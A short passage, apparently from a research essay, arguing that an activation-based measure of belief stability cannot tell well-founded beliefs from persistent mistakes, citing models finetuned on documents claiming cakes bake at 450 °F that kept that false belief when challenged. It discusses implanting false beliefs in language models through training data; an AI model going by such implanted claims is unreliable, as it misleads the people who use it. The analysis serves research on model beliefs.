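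The measure needs access to a model's activations but no outside evidence about the claim, so it can't tell a well-founded belief from a persistent mistake. As Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that survived all counterevidence would be very stable. The models trained on documents about baking cakes at 450 °F, which usually kept their position when another model argued with them, might have scored well.
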